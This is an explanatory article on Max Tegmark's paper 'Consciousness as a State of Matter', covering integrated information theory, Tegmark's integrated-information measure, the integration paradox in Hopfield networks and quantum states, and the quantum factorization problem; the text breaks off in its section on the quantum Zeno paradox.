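# Max Tegmark's "Consciousness as a State of Matter" and the physics of integrated information

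## Tononi's theory and Tegmark's proposal of conscious matter

"Consciousness as a State of Matter" is a paper by Max Tegmark, a physicist and cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the physical properties that conscious matter must have. Tegmark posted it on a preprint server in January 2014, and the journal *Chaos, Solitons and Fractals* published it in 2015. "Conscious" here means having subjective experience, as a person looking at a lamp does and the lamp presumably does not. Both consist of the same few kinds of particles, so Tegmark reasoned that the difference must lie in how the particles are arranged and move relative to one another. He looked for it with the tools physicists use to distinguish states of matter, such as ice and steam.

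Tegmark began with integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi had developed for networks of neuron-like elements. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the degree that it forms a whole that cannot be reduced to its parts. Tegmark extended the theory to arbitrary physical systems, including quantum ones, but the low values he found for integrated information posed a problem. A standard model of brain memory had only about 37 bits, and any quantum state had no more than about a quarter of a bit.

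### Integrated information theory in outline

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) traces IIT to a hypothesis that Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. Every experience comes as one whole and is also one of a vast number that the person could have had instead. Tononi and Edelman proposed that the brain activity behind experience should have both properties. In 2004 Tononi went further with the first version of IIT, which offered a necessary and sufficient basis for consciousness.

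Tegmark took two requirements for a conscious system from a paper that Tononi published in 2008. The system must have a large repertoire of possible states, which means it can store a lot of information. It must also be impossible to split into nearly independent parts, since otherwise each part would be a separate conscious entity. Tononi uses a digital camera's sensor as an example of a system that meets the first requirement but not the second. Its million light-sensitive elements have an enormous number of joint states, but no element affects any other, so the sensor is effectively a million separate devices.

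The theory has changed a good deal since, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from the fact that experience exists and add five properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it is unitary, it has definite borders, and it has structure. They then turn each property into a requirement on the physical system that underlies experience, and they regard the requirements together as necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

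The best-known evidence for IIT comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response at the scalp. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place; in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local and stereotyped. Barrett and colleagues find this encouraging for IIT, but note that it fits weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably some rival theories too. The index researchers calculate from these recordings is a proxy for integrated information, which nobody has computed for a brain. The general idea that integration matters therefore has some experimental support, but the particular formulas have much less.

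### Coins, cuts and quantum states

Tegmark's version uses a few quantities from information theory, which can be illustrated with coins. The entropy of a system is the uncertainty about its state, measured in bits. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy S is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Two independent fair coins have four equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 2 bits. Two fair coins that always land the same way have two equally likely outcomes, so their joint entropy is 1 bit.

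Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one part tells you about the other. The formula is

I = S₁ + S₂ − S,

where S₁ and S₂ are the entropies of the two parts and S is the entropy of the whole. For the independent coins this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. For the matching coins it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

With more than two components, the mutual information depends on where one divides the system. Suppose coin A always matches coin B, and coin C always matches coin D. A cut that puts A and C on one side and B and D on the other separates both matching pairs, so the mutual information across it is 2 bits. Cutting between AB and CD keeps both pairs intact and gives 0 bits. Tononi called the division with the least connection between its parts the "cruelest cut", and Tegmark defined integrated information, Φ, as the mutual information across it. The four coins therefore have Φ =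 0, which seems right because the two pairs are independent.

Tegmark restated this in quantum terms to cover anything made of particles. The density matrix, ρ, describes the state of a quantum system, including any uncertainty about it. Its entropy, −tr ρ log₂ ρ, is the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, so the coins give the same numbers as before. The Hamiltonian, H, gives the system's energy and determines how its state changes over time. If H contains no term linking two parts, no information passes between them. A unitary transformation is a reversible change of description, like rotating the coordinate axes. A factorization is a way to split the system's space of states into subsystems.

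The choice of factorization can change the amount of integrated information. The two matching coins can be described by the face of each coin, or by the face of the first coin and whether the two match. Either record can be worked out from the other. But in the second record, the first entry is a fair coin toss and the second is always "yes", so the entries have no mutual information. The same situation therefore has 1 bit of integrated information under one factorization and 0 under the other. With real coins, the natural description is obvious because the coins are separate pieces of metal, but a density matrix and a Hamiltonian don't include labels that mark out the natural parts of a system.

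### From a gold ring to perceptronium

Ice, water and steam contain the same molecules in different arrangements. Physicists can tell solids, liquids and gases apart by measuring a few bulk properties such as viscosity and compressibility. Tegmark conjectured that consciousness is another state of matter in this sense. There may be many kinds of conscious matter, just as there are many liquids, but they may share some measurable features.

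Tegmark approached the problem in stages, starting with memory. A substance that stores information needs many long-lived states. A name engraved on a gold ring lasts for years, while a name traced on the surface of a pond disappears within a second. The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of stable states. A useful memory should also be easy to write to, and a hard drive is easier to write to than gold.

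Tegmark then describes computronium, the most general substance that can process information as a computer. He took the word from the computer scientists Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus. Computronium needs both memory and complex dynamics, meaning that its next state depends in some complicated way on its present one. This rules out rigid solids, which change too little, and gases, which don't store information.

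Tegmark coined the term "perceptronium" for the most general kind of matter that has subjective experience. It must store and process information, as computronium does, and the information must also be integrated. He also required autonomy, meaning that the system changes a lot with little disturbance from outside. The table below gives his comparison of the states, which has no column for autonomy.

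| State of matter | Many long-lived states | Information integrated | Easily writable | Complex dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | no | no | no | yes |
| Liquid | no | no | no | yes |
| Solid | yes | no | no | no |
| Memory | yes | no | yes | no |
| Computer | yes | ? | yes | yes |
| Consciousness | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Ordinary computer memory does not integrate information, as defined by Φ. Each bit sits in its own cell, and reading one gives no information about the rest, so no information is lost by dividing the memory at the "cruelest cut", the division across which the parts share the least information.

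In the final paper, Tegmark condenses this into four principles. A conscious system can store a substantial amount of information (the information principle) and has a substantial capacity to process it (the dynamics principle). It is substantially independent of the rest of the world, so its behaviour is dominated by internal forces (the independence principle). It also cannot consist of nearly independent parts (the integration principle). Autonomy is the combination of dynamics and independence. Tegmark did not quantify "substantial", so the principles do not set a definite boundary like a melting point.

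Tegmark offered the four conditions as necessary for consciousness and did not claim that a system meeting all of them must be conscious. A clock or a diesel generator, for example, is highly autonomous but stores almost no information, so autonomy alone doesn't show that a system is conscious. This makes his position much easier to defend than IIT's. Barrett and colleagues discuss a well-known objection to IIT that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised in 2014. A large grid of simple logic gates, all of them inactive, has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid grows. They answer that the grid's experience would be minimal, an empty space in which nothing ever happens. Someone who holds Tegmark's principles can answer more simply that an idle grid has no dynamics and so fails one of the conditions, whatever its Φ.

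A fifth principle, utility, states that an evolved conscious system records mainly information that is useful to it. This principle concerns what natural selection favours, and it might explain why creatures with the other four properties came to exist. Unlike the other four, it is not a condition for being conscious, since a system that did not evolve could presumably have experiences of no use to it. The abstract on the preprint server still counts utility among five basic principles, whereas the published paper counts only the other four.

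### Two quantities with one symbol

Tegmark used Tononi's symbol, Φ, for a different quantity. He described two main differences from Tononi's 2008 definition, which applied only to classical systems and measured something like the average integration per bit. Tegmark's Φ also covers quantum systems, and it is a total in bits that can grow with the size of the system.

Tegmark's Φ measures correlation in a state. In IIT 4.0, the current version of the theory, Albantakis and colleagues instead calculate integrated information from transition probabilities, the chances that a system will move from each of its possible states to each of the others when an intervention sets the starting state. They use system integrated information, φₛ, to determine which set of units is conscious, and Φ, a sum over the causal structure inside that set, to measure the quantity of consciousness.

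The two approaches can disagree completely. Imagine two matching coins lying in separate rooms, with nothing connecting them any more. Tegmark's Φ is still 1 bit, because looking at one coin reveals the other. In IIT the pair has no integration, because turning one coin over does nothing to the other. Now imagine two switches, each of which copies the other's previous position, started at random. At any moment their positions are uncorrelated and Tegmark's Φ is zero. Yet each switch depends entirely on the other for what it does next, and in IIT that counts as integration. (Tegmark moved towards measuring processes as well as states in a paper of 2016.)

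Tegmark's Φ also depends on whose uncertainty the entropy represents. If the two matching coins are known to show heads, their joint entropy is zero and so is their mutual information. For a classical system, Φ can therefore be above zero only if more than one state is possible. Tegmark's examples use the state that a cooled system settles into, with every stable configuration equally likely. Albantakis and colleagues also assume that all states are equally likely, but they justify this from the theory, arguing that what a system is for itself should not depend on the statistics an observer happens to have collected. Tegmark's choice is reasonable for measuring how much integrated information a device could hold, but it is less clear that it measures what is present in one particular experience.

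### What makes a set of particles a bit?

IIT begins with a network of units, each of which is on or off. Tegmark saw a gap in this starting point, because the physical world consists of moving particles and someone has to specify which features of which particles make up a unit. He wanted to derive the units from the density matrix ρ and the Hamiltonian H alone, much as one can tell from the form of an atom's Hamiltonian that the atom contains a nucleus and an electron that are nearly independent.

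IIT's defenders answer that a conscious system's units are those that maximize its integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues derive this from a principle of maximal existence, which holds that among overlapping candidate systems, the one that exists is the one that exists the most, as measured by φₛ. The principle determines the system's borders and its grain, meaning whether its units are synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, and whether their states last a millisecond or a second.

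Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, work the rule out in detail. They start with "micro units", the finest units that anyone can observe and manipulate, each with exactly two states. A "macro unit" combines several micro units, or several successive updates, and must also have two states. Two micro units allow 14 definitions of the macro unit's "on" over a single update, and 65,534 over two updates. To prevent people from assembling units out of unrelated bits of matter, Marshall and colleagues require a macro unit to be more integrated than anything that could be made from its own constituents. In one of their simulations, a single micro unit has a φₛ of 0.024. Two of them with a very weak link reach only 0.005 as a pair, so the pair is not a valid unit, though it becomes one when the link is strong.

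In some of their small simulated systems, the macro description has higher integrated information than the micro one, so the rule does not always select the smallest parts. But the result depends on the exact formula. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) repeats a two-unit example with an updated version of φₛ, and whether the macro or the micro description has the higher value then depends on how deterministic the units are.

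This gives a principled way to move from fine units to coarse ones, but it leaves Tegmark's question open at the lowest level. Marshall and colleagues assume a universe that already consists of n two-state units, and a list of units is already a factorization. They also require each unit's next state to be independent of the others' next states, given the present state of the whole. This rules out many relabelings of noisy systems but none of deterministic ones, so the coins described as "first face" and "match or no match" would pass. That leaves the choice of units to depend on what an experimenter can observe and manipulate, which is a sensible rule for a laboratory but an odd foundation for a property that is supposed to be independent of observers.

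The search itself raises further problems. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, examined the previous version, IIT 3.0, where one finds the cruelest cut for each possible graining of a system and then takes the graining with the largest result. They found three places where the recipe gives no definite answer:

- The formula needs a distance between states, and for units with more than two states there are several candidates and no reason to prefer any of them.
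- It needs all past states to be equally likely, which has no meaning for a quantity with an unlimited continuous range. The voltage across a neuron's membrane is one, since nobody can state exact limits for it.
- It needs a system without memory, whose next state depends only on the present one. Brain activity has memory at many levels, and since the maximum runs over all grainings, a single graining with memory is enough to leave Φ undefined.

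IIT 4.0 has a new measure of information that, according to Albantakis and colleagues, is the only one consistent with the theory's postulates. This is at least a reply to the first problem. Barrett and colleagues still raise the other two in 2026. They add that nobody has investigated how to carry out the search over grainings or computed the measure for any real physical system.

Tegmark's Φ avoids most of these problems. It refers to no past state, so memory doesn't affect it, and mutual information doesn't require a distance between states. Barrett and Mediano suggest that a formula based only on a system's instantaneous state may be the only way to solve their second and third problems, although they have in mind the state's geometrical structure. But Tegmark has to address the choice of factorization directly. If the theory doesn't specify which factorization to use, it is natural to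 search all of them for the cruelest cut, and the coin example already suggests what the result would be.

### Is consciousness a state at all?

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2014) raised a more basic objection in *Consciousness and Physics from Scratch*, a few months after the preprint appeared. She called the paper courageous and hoped it would be influential, but she thought "state of matter" was the wrong category because consciousness is a relation. She compared it to leadership, which is somebody leading somebody, not a substance or a property. Consciousness, in her view, is likewise A being aware of B, where B may be A itself. We call A conscious when there is evidence that it is aware of many things, and how many is a matter of degree. She also judged the paper's criteria to be at best necessary, not sufficient.

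Hossenfelder and Tegmark agree about sufficiency. Even if consciousness is a relation, the things related may still have to meet certain conditions. Leadership, for example, requires followers, but it also requires some ability to communicate, which can be studied in the leader alone. Likewise, if A must store and integrate information about B to be aware of B, then Tegmark's conditions on A hold whether or not consciousness is a relation. If Hossenfelder is right, Tegmark could not determine what A is aware of by studying A alone, but his four principles are not meant to do that.

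The independence principle is more open to objection, because a system can't perceive anything outside itself without being influenced by it. Tegmark requires only that internal forces dominate, which leaves room for the senses, and dreams suggest that vivid experience can continue with very little input. Albantakis and colleagues reject the relational view. They don't count the distinction between subject and object, or being about something, as essential properties of experience, because experiences without them are conceivable and people have such experiences in dreams, in meditation and on drugs. This argument relies heavily on reports from unusual states of mind, and someone who shares Hossenfelder's view could reply that a meditator whose experience has no object is still aware of being aware.

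Her complaint about the title is harder to dismiss. She observed that Tegmark does not rigorously pursue the idea of a state of matter after the introduction, and that much of the paper is about how to find separate objects in a fundamental description of the world. The source file on the preprint server still contained his discarded title, "Space, consciousness and the quantum factorization problem", which she thought was more informative.

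## The integration paradox: 37 bits in a brain model, a quarter of a bit in a quantum state

A classical system can, in principle, hold a lot of integrated information (Φ). *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark, 2015) starts with a standard model of magnetism, a grid of n small magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Φ is zero when the grid is very hot and 1 bit when it is very cold, but near the phase transition between order and disorder it grows to roughly √n bits, or about 50 bits for Tegmark's grid of 2,500 magnets.

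### Integration from error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes can integrate more information than magnets. Such a code permits only bit strings that differ enough from one another that one can repair a damaged string. The Hamming(8,4) code permits only 16 of the 256 possible 8-bit strings, and any two of the 16 differ in at least four places, so one can work out any three missing bits from the other five.

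To turn a code into a physical system, Tegmark imagined an energy landscape with one valley for each permitted string, all equally deep. When the system is cold it sits in one of the valleys, each with the same probability. For the Hamming code the entropy of the whole is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the mutual information depends on the cut:

- If the cut separates three bits from the other five, the three have an entropy of 3 bits and the five have 4, because they identify the string. The mutual information is 3 + 4 − 4 = 3 bits.
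- In the worst cut into two groups of four, each group always contains an even number of ones, so three of its bits determine the fourth. Each group has an entropy of 3 bits, and the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 bits.

Tegmark calculates Φ separately for each size of cut, and his large values are for cuts into equal halves. If he took the minimum over cuts of every size, Φ would be at most 1 bit for any system of classical bits, because one possible cut separates a single bit from the rest, and a single bit can't share more than one bit of information with anything else.

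For larger systems, Tegmark found that choosing the permitted strings at random works almost as well as the best possible choice. Φ is low if very few strings are permitted, because there is little information to integrate, and zero if all 2ⁿ are permitted, because the bits are then independent. In his tests with 14 bits, the best number was about 2⁷ strings, and in general it is about 2^(n/2). Half the bits then carry information, the other half provide redundancy, and Φ comes within a couple of bits of n/2. For the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain, Φ would be about 50 billion bits.

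But such a system would be hard to build, because its physics has to single out the permitted strings from all the others. Specifying k strings out of 2ⁿ takes about k(n − log₂ k) bits. For a random code with 2^(n/2) strings, that is (n/2)·2^(n/2) bits. With 100 neurons this is already 5.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, several hundred times the number of synapses in a human brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, the number of bits has about 15 billion digits, and the universe has only about 10⁸⁹ particles to store them in.

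### The 37 bits of a Hopfield network

Tegmark therefore turned to a model that a brain could plausibly implement. A Hopfield network consists of neurons that are either on or off, with a connection of adjustable strength between each pair. The neurons update one at a time, each switching on if the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, until the network settles into a stable pattern, which is a memory. If it starts from a damaged version of a memory, it usually settles into the correct one, much as a person can recall a song's lyrics from a slightly wrong fragment. The network can store memories through Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

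With Hebbian learning, n neurons can store at most about 0.14n patterns. Chaudhuri and Fiete (2017), in *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states*, give a rough explanation of why no learning rule can make this number grow faster than n. The network has about n² connections and each holds a few bits, while an arbitrary pattern takes n bits to describe, so there is room for about n patterns.

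The network's state at any moment only identifies which of its patterns it is in, so the state holds log₂(0.14n) bits, or about 34 bits for 10¹¹ neurons. Tegmark dropped the factor of 0.14 and got log₂ n, about 37 bits. Even if those bits are perfectly integrated, Φ can't exceed 37 bits. The connections hold far more, a few terabytes by Tegmark's estimate, just as a library can be enormous even though a short catalogue number identifies any book in it.

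The 37-bit estimate is generous because it assumes a fully connected network, which at this size would have about 5 × 10²¹ connections. Tegmark estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each storing a quarter of a bit. Those synapses could store only about 250 arbitrary patterns of 10¹¹ bits, so the network's state would carry 8 bits.

In the magazine version of his paper, Tegmark (2014) compared 37 bits to a few words of text. Experience seems to contain much more than that, and he called the discrepancy the integration paradox. If consciousness requires both information and integration, he concluded, at least one of these must be true:

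1. The brain uses a cleverer code than a Hopfield network does.
2. Experience contains much less information than it seems to.
3. The definition of integrated information needs to change, or needs an additional principle alongside it.

### Could the brain use a better code?

Random codes take the enormous number of bits given above to specify, but a code with some structure can take far fewer. Adding together different combinations of just four strings from the Hamming code generates all 16, so 32 bits are enough to specify it. Tegmark suggested studying codes of this kind and looking for error correction in the brain. Whether neurons could implement such a code is still an open question.

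One approach is to let connections join more than two neurons. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) develops such networks, called "dense associative memory". On its own, this approach gives a limited gain. According to Chaudhuri and Fiete, a network of n neurons with three-way connections can store about n² patterns. With 10¹¹ neurons, the state would then carry about 73 bits, but the network would need up to 10³³ connections.

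Other dense associative memories store exponentially many patterns, but the exponent can be misleading. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) discusses an earlier design in which visible neurons represent the pattern and hidden neurons link them. Its capacity is exponential in the number of visible neurons, but only one hidden neuron stays active at the end of a recall, so every memory needs its own hidden neuron. If n counts all the neurons, the number of memories is again at most proportional to n, and the state again carries about log₂ n bits.

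Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues removed this limit by allowing several hidden neurons to be active together. Each hidden neuron now represents a component that many memories share. If there are many more visible neurons than hidden ones, every on-off combination of the hidden neurons is stable, so h hidden neurons give 2^h memories. In one experiment, they stored 60,000 images of handwritten digits in a network with 784 visible and 50 hidden neurons, and got 57,913 distinct stable states. A Hopfield network of the same total size could store about 117 patterns.

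They did not calculate Φ, but one can estimate it for cuts into equal halves. Every visible neuron's activity depends on all the hidden neurons. Their simulations of capacity used 100 visible neurons per hidden one, and at that ratio either half has more than enough visible neurons to identify the whole state. The mutual information between the halves is then about one bit per hidden neuron. At the same ratio, 10¹⁴ synapses could connect a million hidden neurons to 100 million visible ones, giving a Φ of about a million bits. But each hidden neuron would need 100 million connections, and the average in the brain is about a thousand by Tegmark's figures.

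Chaudhuri and Fiete's network avoids such dense wiring. Each small group of neurons checks a few input neurons (two to six in their simulations) and pushes them towards combinations that satisfy the check. The number of stable states still grows exponentially with the total number of neurons, and the network can correct errors in a fixed fraction of its inputs. It can therefore recover any small enough fraction of the inputs from the rest, which is the property that gave the Hamming code its 3 bits.

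Neither network can store an exponential number of *arbitrary* patterns. The patterns have to share components or obey the same local rules, which Chaudhuri and Fiete argue is a reasonable restriction because natural inputs aren't random. The 37-bit limit applies to one kind of network, not to neurons in general, so a better code is a serious answer to the problem. But this work shows only that such networks are possible, not that the brain uses one for conscious experience.

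### How much information is in an experience?

The second possibility is that people overestimate how much they experience at once. Tegmark cited psychophysical estimates that about 10⁷ bits reach the brain from the senses each second, and that a person is aware of only 10 to 50 of them.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reported an even larger gap in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarizes their calculation. They estimated the input at about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second, based on roughly 6 million cone cells in one eye at about 270 bits per second each. They estimated the output at about 10 bits per second, averaged over activities such as typing, speaking, memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

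These are rates, while 37 bits is an amount present at one time, so a comparison needs a duration. Tegmark suggested that a human has to hold information for perhaps a tenth of a second to experience it. In that time, a rate of 10 bits per second delivers 1 bit, and 50 bits per second delivers 5. If these rates measured the content of experience, a Hopfield network's 37 bits would be more than enough, and there would be no paradox.

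They probably do not. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits per second counts only what changes the outcome of a task. When someone types, choosing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. By this standard, a person lying in the grass and looking at the sky produces almost no information, however rich the view. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also describes the figure itself as contested and gives higher rates for particular activities, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading.

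Tononi's argument depends on how many different experiences the person could have had instead, and behaviour reveals only a few of those differences. Slow output could come from an experience that contains little information, or from a rich one that the person can report only a little at a time. These measurements make it less obvious that 37 bits is too few, without showing that it is enough.

### A quarter of a bit

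The problem is much more severe in quantum systems. A Bell pair consists of two maximally entangled qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Neither qubit has a definite state of its own, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair is in a definite state, so its entropy is 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, twice the maximum for two classical bits.

But this assumes that the two qubits are the right parts. Quantum mechanics allows infinitely many other factorizations, so Tegmark took the smallest mutual information that any unitary transformation U can produce:

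Φ = min over U of I(UρU†).

One of these transformations turns the Bell pair into two qubits that are both "up" and share no information, so Φ falls from 2 bits to 0. Φ also falls to 0 for any other system in a single definite quantum state. For two matching classical bits, it falls from 1 bit to 0, as it did for the coins.

Tegmark makes the search manageable with a theorem from Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph. The mutual information is always lowest in a description where ρ is diagonal, with its eigenvalues as the diagonal entries. One can then arrange the eigenvalues in a table, with rows for the states of one part and columns for the states of the other, and try every order. Φ is zero if some order makes each entry equal to its row total times its column total. Equal eigenvalues meet this condition whenever they fill a complete rectangle.

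With two qubits the table is two by two. Two equal eigenvalues fill a row and four fill the whole table, but three can't form a rectangle. The most integrated state has eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each part has probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.918 bits. The whole has three equally likely states and an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. So Φ = 2 × 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits.

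Larger systems integrate less information, because a larger table offers more ways to arrange the eigenvalues in something close to a rectangle. With four qubits the table is four by four, and the most integrated state has five equal eigenvalues. The arrangement that minimizes integration puts three in one row and two in the next, which leaves 0.971 + 1.522 − 2.322 = 0.171 bits. For 20 qubits, Tegmark gives 0.042 bits. He bases the claim that the most integrated states have this form, with some eigenvalues equal and the rest zero, on a numerical search. He supports it with a heuristic argument but doesn't prove it.

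Tegmark concluded that the definition had to change. The limit applies to every state of every quantum system, so no code can exceed it. Yet anyone reading a sentence is aware of more than a quarter of a bit. In the magazine version, he proposed that the processing of information must be integrated, rather than the information a system holds at one instant.

The comparison between 37 bits and a quarter of a bit is a little misleading, however, because most of the drop has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. By the theorem, rearranging the eigenvalues is enough to reach the minimum, and that amounts to relabeling a list of classical states. If the classical calculation allowed the same freedom, the Hamming code would lose all its integration, because its 16 strings could be renamed so that four bits vary freely and the other four are always zero. Tegmark notes that classical changes of variables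 can have this effect too. For example, an atom's average motion is completely independent of the motions inside it, although none of its particles is completely independent of the others.

One could also avoid the quarter-bit limit by restricting which factorizations count. That would still change the definition, and Tegmark would need a physical reason for the restriction. His conclusion holds, but it leaves open whether the problem is measuring a static state or allowing every possible factorization.

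### Why take the minimum?

In *Consciousness and Physics from Scratch*, Hossenfelder saw no good reason to define integration by the unitary transformation that removes the most entanglement between subsystems. She did not find it surprising that such transformations can remove entanglement. If the transformation is only a change of description, it should also apply to the Hamiltonian and changes nothing observable, so there is no point in looking for a minimum. If it is a physical operation, it produces a different system, and the original system's integration can't be inferred from the new system's low integration.

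Tegmark's method is clearly meant as a change of description. The best defense of it is that changing the description leaves the observations the same but changes what counts as a part, and Φ depends on the parts. Tegmark wants to derive the parts from ρ and H, which explains why he considers many factorizations, but not why the lowest value of Φ should be the true one. Being able to relabel the matching coins doesn't make them seem less unified. Hossenfelder also pointed out that Tegmark's subsystems need not be local, meaning confined to particular places, whereas the objects he wants to recover are.

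### Quantum versions of integrated information theory

Whether the quarter-bit limit holds in other quantum versions depends mainly on whether they search every factorization. *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (2014) searches them all. It defines integrated information using the quantum relative entropy, which measures how far a state is from the combination of its separate parts. For two parts, this equals the mutual information, so Tegmark's limit also applies here.

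Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018), in *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, began instead with a given network of quantum systems. They adapted IIT 3.0 and minimized only over ways of dividing the given systems into two groups. Their Φ also depends on how the network changes over time. In one example, every qubit joins in a single shared interaction, and Φ roughly doubles with each added qubit. They add up distances between states, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so their Φ is not measured in bits, but it has no universal ceiling of a quarter.

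They found that a Bell pair has a Φ of 3/4 even if nothing happens to it. They also noted that one could minimize over every factorization, including "virtual" divisions, which would be a much stricter test and extremely hard to compute. For the unchanging Bell pair, their own results imply that this minimum is zero, because some factorization turns the pair into two unentangled qubits, and unentangled qubits that don't change have a Φ of zero.

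In *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (2023), Albantakis, Prentner and Durham object that this version doesn't reproduce the results of classical IIT for systems that behave classically. They built a version from IIT 4.0 that does. So far it covers only φ, the integrated information of a particular set of units within a system, not the quantities that determine in IIT whether the whole system is conscious. They applied it to a CNOT gate, a standard quantum operation that can entangle two qubits. When the gate produces a Bell pair, the pair has a φ of 2 "ibits", IIT's own unit of information, and neither qubit has any φ alone.

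| Version | Divisions considered | Bell pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | every factorization | 0 bits |
| *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* | every factorization | 0 |
| Zanardi and colleagues | groups of given systems | 3/4 (sum of distances) |
| Albantakis and colleagues | groups of given qubits | 2 ibits |

The two versions with positive values avoid the limit by assuming what Tegmark was trying to derive. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham acknowledge this, calling the quantum factorization problem a serious issue but leaving it outside the scope of their work. They also note that a further unitary transformation would typically change their values of φ.

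## How the world divides into objects: independence, change and the quantum factorization problem

The density matrix ρ and the Hamiltonian H of the entire universe allow infinitely many factorizations. The quantum factorization problem is the question of why observers perceive the factorization in which the world consists of objects in space.

Tegmark illustrates this with the electromagnetic field. One can split the field by place, so that each part is the field in one small region. Neighbouring regions influence each other, and light carries information between them. One can also split it by frequency, so that each part is a wave pattern that extends through all of space and oscillates at its own rate. These patterns don't affect each other, so no information passes between them. Both descriptions are equally correct, but people perceive the world as divided by place.

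Observers also perceive a hierarchy of objects. An ice cube in a drink seems to be one object because its parts are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the drink. The same is true of molecules and atoms, and of planets and galaxies. Tegmark defines an object's robustness as the energy per part needed to break it up, divided by the energy per part needed to break up the larger object it belongs to. All ten kinds of object in his comparison have a robustness of at least ten, and for a typical atomic nucleus it is about 100,000.

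Tegmark thought a theory of observers might explain why we perceive the world as divided into particular objects. If a conscious observer is an integrated and fairly independent system, the principles that identify observers in the density matrix ρ and the Hamiltonian H may also determine how those observers perceive the world as divided. He saw a precedent in Hugh Everett's work on quantum measurement, which explained why results look random by assuming only that observers can record information.

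Tegmark wrote that the problem had received almost no attention, but the physicist Wojciech Zurek had already pointed it out in 1998. Fields (2012), in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, quotes Zurek's remark that "it is far from clear how one can define systems" from the total Hamiltonian and the space of all states.

### Making the interaction as small as possible

Tegmark first proposed using only the independence principle. He would find the factorization in which two parts interact least, divide each part the same way, and stop when any further division would produce parts that interact strongly. He hoped this would reproduce the familiar hierarchy of objects.

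For any factorization into two parts, the Hamiltonian is a sum of four terms:

H = H₀ + H₁ + H₂ + H₃.

H₀ is a constant, the average energy, and has no physical effect. H₁ and H₂ are internal terms that each involve only one part. H₁ is the average of H over the states of the second part, minus H₀, and H₂ is calculated the same way by averaging over the first part. H₃ is the interaction term, which remains after subtracting the other three terms from H.

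Tegmark measures the size of a term by squaring the magnitudes of all its entries, adding them up and taking the square root. He proved that H₃ is smallest in the energy eigenbasis, the description in which H is diagonal and every basis state has a definite energy. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The squared sizes of the four terms add up to the squared size of H. That total and H₀ are the same in every factorization, so making H₃ as small as possible means making H₁ and H₂ together as large as possible.
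2. Within each part, one can choose a description that makes the internal term diagonal. This doesn't change the factorization, and H₁ and H₂ then depend only on the diagonal entries of H.
3. The list of diagonal entries is always a weighted average of different orderings of the energies.
4. The combined squared size of H₁ and H₂ is a convex function, so its value for an average can't exceed the largest value among the orderings that go into the average. Some ordering of the energies themselves is therefore at least as good.

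It remains to find the best ordering. For two qubits with energies 0, 1, 2 and 4, one arranges the energies in the same kind of two-by-two table as the eigenvalues of ρ. The best arrangement has 0 and 1 in the first row and 2 and 4 in the second. Each energy is then the sum of these terms:

| Energy | Constant | Row term | Column term | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
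| 1 | 1.75 | −1.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

The interaction in each cell has size (0 + 4 − 1 − 2)/4 = 1/4. Other arrangements leave 3/4 or 5/4. With energies 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same formula gives (0 + 3 − 1 − 2)/4 = 0, so the qubits are completely independent. The row then contributes 0 or 2 and the column 0 or 1, like the digits of a binary number. In the same way, an oscillator with 2^b evenly spaced energies separates into b independent qubits, even though people perceive an oscillator such as a pendulum as a single object.

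### The Quantum Zeno Paradox

The theorem leads to a world in which nothing happens. In the energy eigenbasis, H₁, H₂ and H₃ are all diagonal, so the interaction depends only on which energy state each part is in. Such an interaction causes decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions (combinations) of different states, here states of different energy.

But a quantum system changes only if it is in a superposition of different energies. In suitable units, the entries of a system's density matrix evolve under its own Hamiltonian as

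ρₘₙ(t) = ρₘₙ(0) · exp[i(Eₘ − Eₙ)t].

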